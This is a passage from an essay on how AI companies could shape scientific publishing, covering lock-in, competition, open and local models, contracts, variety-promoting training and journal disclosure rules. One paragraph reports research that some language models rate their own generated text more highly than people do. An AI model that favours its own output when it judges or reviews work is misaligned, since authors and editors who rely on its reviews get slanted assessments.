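Some firms have a stake in several stages of publishing. The German group Holtzbrinck is the largest shareholder in the publisher Springer Nature and owns Digital Science, whose portfolio includes the LaTeX editor Overleaf and the research database Dimensions. Prism went further by combining writing, literature search and a "Paper Review" feature in one program.

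An AI company could gain a new kind of lock-in if its models were used both to write papers and to review them. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that some models rate their own text more highly than people think it deserves. If a journal screened submissions with one company's model and that model had the same bias, authors would have a reason to write with it too, even if a rival's model wrote better. No journal is known to have created this incentive.

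Publishers mostly deal with a paper after scientists have finished it. They can reject it, charge for it or ask for changes, but they seldom write any of it. An AI company's model can contribute to every draft, whichever journal the paper goes to, so the company's influence starts earlier and extends across publishers.

An AI company also has a weaker position than a publisher like Elsevier because its customers can switch more easily. An author who stops using ChatGPT can get an abstract polished somewhere else the same day, but no other publisher sells the papers a library loses when it drops Elsevier.

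### What competition can and can't do

Competition among AI companies is already strong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have products for scientists. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI offered California's state agencies ChatGPT with no fee per user and half-price usage, months after the agencies got a similar deal for Claude. Independent tools also make it easier to change supplier. Lattice's *A workspace for your research* describes a LaTeX editor that runs on the author's Mac, works with AI agents from several companies and synchronises with Overleaf.

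Someone who only pastes paragraphs into a chat window might need ten minutes to change provider. At $50 an hour, that makes *S* about $8, which is far too little to let a provider raise its price much. The models' uniformity also makes switching easier, because an author loses little if the next model writes almost the same abstract. Greater similarity between models therefore makes authors less dependent on any one company, though it also makes their prose less diverse.

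Authors also have the final say over their text because they can reject any suggestion, and OpenAI's survey found that scientists stay involved after they hand a task to ChatGPT. But authors have no say over help that a provider never offers. The same survey found that 68% of scientists had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, so losing a model could affect their ideas as well as their prose.

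| What the provider does | When scientists can easily cope | When they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the price | They use a simple chat window and can switch in minutes | Their university has built its systems and training around one product |
| Blocks a country | Local or open-weight models are good enough | They need an ability that only the blocked models have |
| Retires a version | They need only the finished text | Their results depend on that version |
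| Withholds the newest model | Older models can do the task | Competitors are already using the new one |
| Withdraws sponsorship | Other donors will pay | AI companies fund most of the field |

Price is probably the weakest of these sources of power at present, though it could become stronger if companies merge or if one model becomes much better than the rest. Competition protects researchers less when a company retires a closed model, because no rival can supply a copy of it.

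Competition also doesn't help researchers when all the suppliers impose the same restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit what their standard products will do in parts of biology, so a virologist who switches from one to the other may get the same refusal. A government order that covered every American provider would have a similar effect.

Withholding the newest model can matter most when two groups are racing for the same result. Suppose both expect to need another ten months, and a provider gives only one of them a model that doubles its speed. That group finishes in five months. If the other group gets the model two months later, it does the remaining eight months' work in four and finishes in six. The one-month lead, which the first group did nothing to earn, could decide which group publishes first.

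## What could protect independence and diversity?

A laboratory that loses access to one company's model can often switch to another's, but switching won't make its prose more distinctive if both models write alike. A remedy for one harm can also worsen another. A scientist who shows every draft to three companies depends less on any one of them, but a breach at any of the three could expose the drafts. If each company had an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 3%.

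| Remedy | Helps most with | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and public models | Dependence, hidden changes by a provider | Uniform prose |
| Running a model locally | Exposed drafts, dependence | Uniform prose, narrowed ideas |
| Using several providers | Dependence | Uniform prose, exposed drafts |
| Better contracts | Exposed drafts, sudden changes | Uniform prose, government orders |
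| Training and prompts that favour variety | Uniform prose, narrowed ideas | Exposed drafts, dependence |
| Drafting before asking for help | Narrowed ideas | Uniform prose, exposed drafts |
| Disclosure rules | Finding out who uses which model, and for what | Every harm, until someone acts on the information |

### Public and open models

Arthur Spirling, a political scientist at New York University, argued early on that scientists should build their own models. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he warned that companies could change their training data or business plans at any time. One alternative was BLOOM, which the company Hugging Face built with more than 1,000 volunteer researchers and some French government money. Researchers could also use Meta's LLaMA, but only as long as Meta kept releasing its models.

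Some developers now publish their models' training data and code as well as the weights. If one of these fully open models favours certain claims, outsiders can look for the cause in its training data. When only the weights are public, they can usually only measure the slant.

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the largest fully open models. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the public investment in this and related models at more than 10 million GPU hours (a GPU is a chip used to train AI), plus money from the board that oversees the two universities.

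Apertus is well behind the best commercial models. An engineer whose company uses it estimated that the first version was already two years behind the best American models when it came out (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). In the developers' own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter version did much worse than open-weight models of similar size at programming, mathematics and reasoning. Part of the gap exists because the developers chose to train only on data they could publish and had the right to use.

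Liip, a Zurich software agency, found that version 1.5, released in July 2026, gave more useful answers than the earlier version and was more likely to indicate when it lacked information. It still trailed commercial models in how well the sources supported each part of an answer, which Liip considers the most important test. Scientists would presumably agree, since an unsupported claim in a paper's Discussion section is worse than awkward wording.

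People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but its community lead knows of only about 70 outside deployments. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes its use in a newsroom, in medical AI research and in the canton of Ticino, which translates sensitive government documents with it. None of these examples involves scientists writing papers, but many scientists whose first language isn't English also need accurate translation of text they can't send to a company. Translation may not require a model that excels at mathematics, so Apertus could already be good enough for some of the most common uses of AI in papers.

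Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version as the strongest fully open model of its kind. It also reports that the model comes close to Qwen 3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, despite training on about a sixth as much text. But in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Nathan Lambert, who helped to build Olmo, calls the models "far from the frontier in performance", even for their size. Lambert also thinks that fully open methods for the later stages of training are falling further behind.

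Researchers use Olmo mostly to study AI. Lambert describes visiting a leading university where many graduate students were building on it. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its open models and data to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. This work could help protect scientists from slanted models, even if they don't use Olmo to write.

Public and charitable funding can be as fragile as a company's goodwill. GeekWire reports that at least ten of Ai2's staff, including the core of the Olmo team, have moved to Microsoft. Ai2's main funder now considers individual proposals instead of providing an overall annual budget. The chair of Ai2's board said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit".

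Ai2 still leads a five-year project to build open models for American scientists. Jon Peddie Research reports that the National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million in money and equipment. Together they provide about $30 million a year, a little more than twice what California State University alone pays OpenAI. The project makes scientists less dependent on companies that sell language models, but Nvidia provides about half of its support.

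In August 2026 the US Department of Energy announced that it would develop open-weight models for science with companies, national laboratories and universities, according to DeepTech深科技's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026).

Europe has several public projects to build language models. OpenEuroLLM brings together 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres, with a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. A year after the project began, its *First year progress and next steps* (March 2026) still described "first steps" towards its models. A separate group has released EuroLLM-22B, which the University of Edinburgh presents as an answer to the "uncertain availability" of large companies' models.

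The most ambitious European plan is for a model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that the European Commission has chosen a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build it. The model will be openly available, but few laboratories will have a computer large enough to run it.

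Some of these projects could protect diversity of language, which English-centred models don't. About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open-weight model for 34 European languages, whose developers repeated text from the smaller languages and alternated between training on equal shares of each language and on their natural shares. A Latvian scientist with a model that writes good Latvian could work out an argument in Latvian and translate it later, which might preserve distinctions that would disappear in a first draft in English.

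Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence, because governments have interests too. The European Commission has released a translation and summarising model under a licence that lets users modify and reuse it, but according to Slator, only organisations based in the EU can obtain it. A laboratory in Nairobi is no better off than if a company had blocked Kenya. Open weights offer stronger protection than public ownership, because neither a government nor a company can easily take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

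### Running a model locally

The main obstacle to running a model on one's own machine is memory. A model's weights take up roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The chat version of Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, needs

32 billion × 2 bytes = 64 gigabytes

Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 16 gigabytes. The software and the text being processed need a few more gigabytes, but the model still fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, or on a laptop whose graphics processor can use 32. Compressed the same way, the large version of Apertus needs about 35 gigabytes, and a 400-billion-parameter model needs about 200, which requires a server.

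Speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read its memory. A model like Olmo 3.1 uses all its weights for every token, so if the weights take up 16 gigabytes, a machine that reads 400 gigabytes a second can produce at most 400 / 16 = 25 tokens a second. A 300-word abstract is about 400 tokens and would take at least 16 seconds. That's slower than ChatGPT but usable for polishing. An assistant that reads 50 papers before suggesting an experiment would be much more frustrating at this speed.

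For confidential work, a laboratory that runs a model on its own computer doesn't have to trust a provider's promises about stored text, though it still has to secure that computer. *A tutorial on open-source large language models for behavioral science* (Hussain, Binz and colleagues, 2024) recommends open models partly because psychologists often handle health records or data about children.

A local copy of a model changes only if its owner changes it. Developers can update or withdraw open-weight models, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to keep a copy where they can and to record when and where they downloaded it. They also recommend recording the hardware and software, because these can affect the output. Compression can also affect it, so a laboratory that has tested its editing instructions on the full model should test them again on the compressed one.

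None of this makes prose more varied. If 1,000 laboratories download the same file and use the same instructions, they will sample text from the same probabilities, just as they would if they used a company's server. A public model may even produce text similar to a private company's model, since one version of Olmo 3 was trained on examples written by OpenAI's models.

Scientists who run a model locally have more ways to change its output. They can train it further on their own papers or raise its temperature, a setting that most chat windows don't offer. In the earlier example with five ways to continue "These results", doubling the temperature would exactly undo the sharpening, and the chance of two authors getting the same phrase would fall from 61% to 33%. Real models make more mistakes as the temperature rises, so scientists would have to check the text more carefully.

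Scientists without suitable computers could share a university server. If 5,000 scientists each made 20 requests a day and replies averaged 500 tokens, they would need 50 million tokens a day. A server that produces 2,000 tokens a second across simultaneous requests would generate 57.6 million in eight hours, which is barely enough for average demand. A few servers could handle peaks, such as the afternoon before a grant deadline. A large university could therefore afford the hardware, but it would also need staff to maintain the system and a policy on who may read the stored text.

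### Several providers, portable files and better contracts

Using several providers protects scientists best when the providers are unlikely to fail or change their terms for the same reason. Two American companies offer little protection against an American government order. Combining a company's model with an open-weight model run locally is better, because no single decision is likely to remove both.

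Open-weight models also let scientists switch hosting companies without switching models. If three companies host the same version of Olmo, a laboratory that dislikes one company's price or privacy terms can move to another and keep using the instructions it has already tested. With a closed model, the laboratory may have to accept new terms or adapt to a different model.

Authors can switch writing tools more easily if they keep papers in formats that many programs can read, such as LaTeX or plain text. It also helps to store comments and instructions outside the tool, because an export may leave them out, as Prism's did.

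A laboratory could also keep a small test set of its own old paragraphs, each with a qualifier that matters. In an afternoon, it might find that its present model preserves 48 of 50 qualifiers and a possible replacement preserves 39, a difference that no general ranking of models would show. It could repeat the test after an update to check whether the present model had become worse.

Universities have more bargaining power than individual authors. Besides negotiating over training on drafts, they could insist on a fixed deletion date, a full export at the end of the contract, and notice before the provider changes a model's behaviour, including any limits that users wouldn't see. They could also ask to keep a named model version for two years, which would cover most papers from first draft to publication. No provider seems to promise this yet.

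A contract can't prevent a government from restricting a model or a court from demanding records. It also helps only if the university can detect a breach and leave the provider. The advance-notice clause is probably the most valuable for scientific independence, because a scientist who knows about a restriction can work around it.

### Training and prompting for variety

Developers can train a model to give varied answers as well as good ones. 刘's *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (2026) describes DARLING, a method that scientists at Johns Hopkins University proposed in 2025. DARLING rewards a model for the quality of each answer, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, but also for giving answers to the same question that differ from each other.

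A simplified version shows why this needn't reward nonsense. Suppose a model gives ten metaphors for time. Eight involve a river, one involves a thief, and one is gibberish. A judge scores the river and thief metaphors at 0.8 each for quality and the gibberish at 0.1. The developer multiplies each score by the share of the other nine answers that express a different idea.

| Answer | Quality | Share of other answers that differ | Reward |
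|---|---|---|---|
| Each river | 0.8 | 2/9 | 0.18 |
| Thief | 0.8 | 9/9 | 0.80 |
| Gibberish | 0.1 | 9/9 | 0.10 |

Training on quality alone would reward the river and the thief equally. DARLING rewards the thief more than four times as much as the river, so the model learns to produce the thief more often, and the gibberish still gets the smallest reward. In its developers' tests on creative writing and competition mathematics, DARLING improved both quality and variety compared with training on quality alone. More variety therefore doesn't always mean lower quality, but neither task is much like polishing an abstract. Providers also have little commercial reason to adopt such a method if each customer sees only one answer.

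Scientists can already ask a model for several alternatives. 刘 reports that researchers at Meta and MIT had a model first identify the type of task, such as mathematics or creative writing, and then choose a prompt that encourages the appropriate kind of variety. In algebra, asking for several solutions broadened the approaches without reducing quality, though a task such as correcting grammar may have only one right answer.

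Offering alternatives helps more when authors choose evenly among them. If a model offers everyone the same three continuations of "These results" and authors choose evenly, two authors will match 33% of the time, as often as people writing alone did in the earlier example. But if 80% take the first option and 10% take each of the others, they will match 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time, slightly more than when the model offered one phrase. Shuffling the order for each author would make matches less common without lowering quality.

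The measured gains from prompting are modest. The bolder prompts in Wenger and Kenett's experiment closed about two-fifths of the gap between models and people, and those tests rewarded originality, while many journal editors do not. An author can instead give the model samples of their own writing and ask it to preserve the style. That could keep a paper sounding like its author, but it sends more text to the provider and may make an anonymous review easier to trace to its writer.

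Writing a first draft before asking for help probably protects ideas better than prose, because the author has already chosen the argument and the model has less chance to supply one. In the rewriting experiments, the students' essays and the scientific abstracts were complete before a model rewrote them, but the rewrites still tended to become more alike. Light users in the experiment on money and happiness kept their variety, but they may have had more to say in the first place.

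Writing a draft before using a model takes longer, especially for people writing in a second language. They could write notes or a full draft in their own language and have a model translate the text. The prose might still sound like everyone else's, but they would have decided what to claim themselves.

### What disclosure rules can reveal

Journals agree that an AI model can't be an author, but they differ on which uses authors must report. *Nature* and its sister journals adopted a rule that authors should document LLM use, usually in the Methods section, but exempted AI-assisted copy editing. Elsevier's rule called for a statement naming the tool and its purpose, except for basic grammar and spelling checks. *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023, then lifted the ban that November and began asking authors to report the tool, its version and the full prompt.

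Funders also differ in their rules on generative AI. Since December 2023, the US National Science Foundation has encouraged applicants to say how they used it. The National Institutes of Health went further in September 2025, when it stopped considering applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' own original ideas. That rule directly addresses the narrowing of ideas, but it is hard to enforce because detecting AI prose doesn't show whose idea it describes.

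Many researchers don't disclose their use of AI. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, report on a survey of about 1,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature and a consultancy. A third had never disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing, and 39% said they always did. Among senior academics, 47% said they always disclosed it. In medicine, 70% said they always did and only 9% said they never did.

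The medical figure is difficult to reconcile with published papers. If 89% of biomedical papers had some AI help and 70% of those disclosed it, about 62% would contain a disclosure statement, but Abrishami found acknowledgements in only 17% of biology preprints. Biology preprints differ from medical journal articles, and some authors may disclose AI use only on a submission form that readers never see. Some survey respondents may also have given the answer they thought a publisher wanted. Others could truthfully say they always follow the rules, because the rules exempt the editing they do.

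Once most authors use AI, readers learn almost nothing from a statement that only discloses its use. Naming the model, its version and the kind of help would be much more informative. Researchers could then calculate each provider's share of AI-assisted papers. They could also test whether using more providers makes prose more varied, by comparing papers polished with the same model and papers polished with different ones. If a company admitted that one version of its model had weakened users' claims, editors could find the papers that might need checking.

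Voluntary statements could still mislead readers. Suppose 100 papers had AI help, 60 with editing only and 40 with drafting. If half of the editing group but only a tenth of the drafting group disclose it, readers will see 30 statements about editing and four about drafting. Editing would seem to account for 88% of AI use when the true share is 60%. Requiring everyone to answer the same few questions would reduce this bias, though it wouldn't stop people from lying.

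Publishers are trying to agree on common categories for AI use. STM, their trade association, recommended a way to classify and label it in September 2025, and the World Conference on Research Integrity created a track in May 2026 to develop a global standard. A short form would be enough for most purposes. Authors could select the model, then tick whether it had corrected, translated, rewritten or drafted text, or suggested ideas. *Science* asked for every prompt, which gives readers more to examine, but an author who has edited a paper with AI for six months may have hundreds of prompts to report.

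Disclosure also places a greater burden on authors who write in a second language. They are more likely to have used AI, so they would have more forms to fill in and more chances to break a rule by mistake. Reviewers who distrust AI prose might also rate authors who disclose using it lower than those who use it without saying so.

Journals could avoid some of this by hiding the form from reviewers and publishing it only after acceptance. They could also treat language editing as a routine use that authors record but don't have to justify. An author who had ChatGPT correct a paper's articles and prepositions would then have no more to explain than one who paid a human editor.
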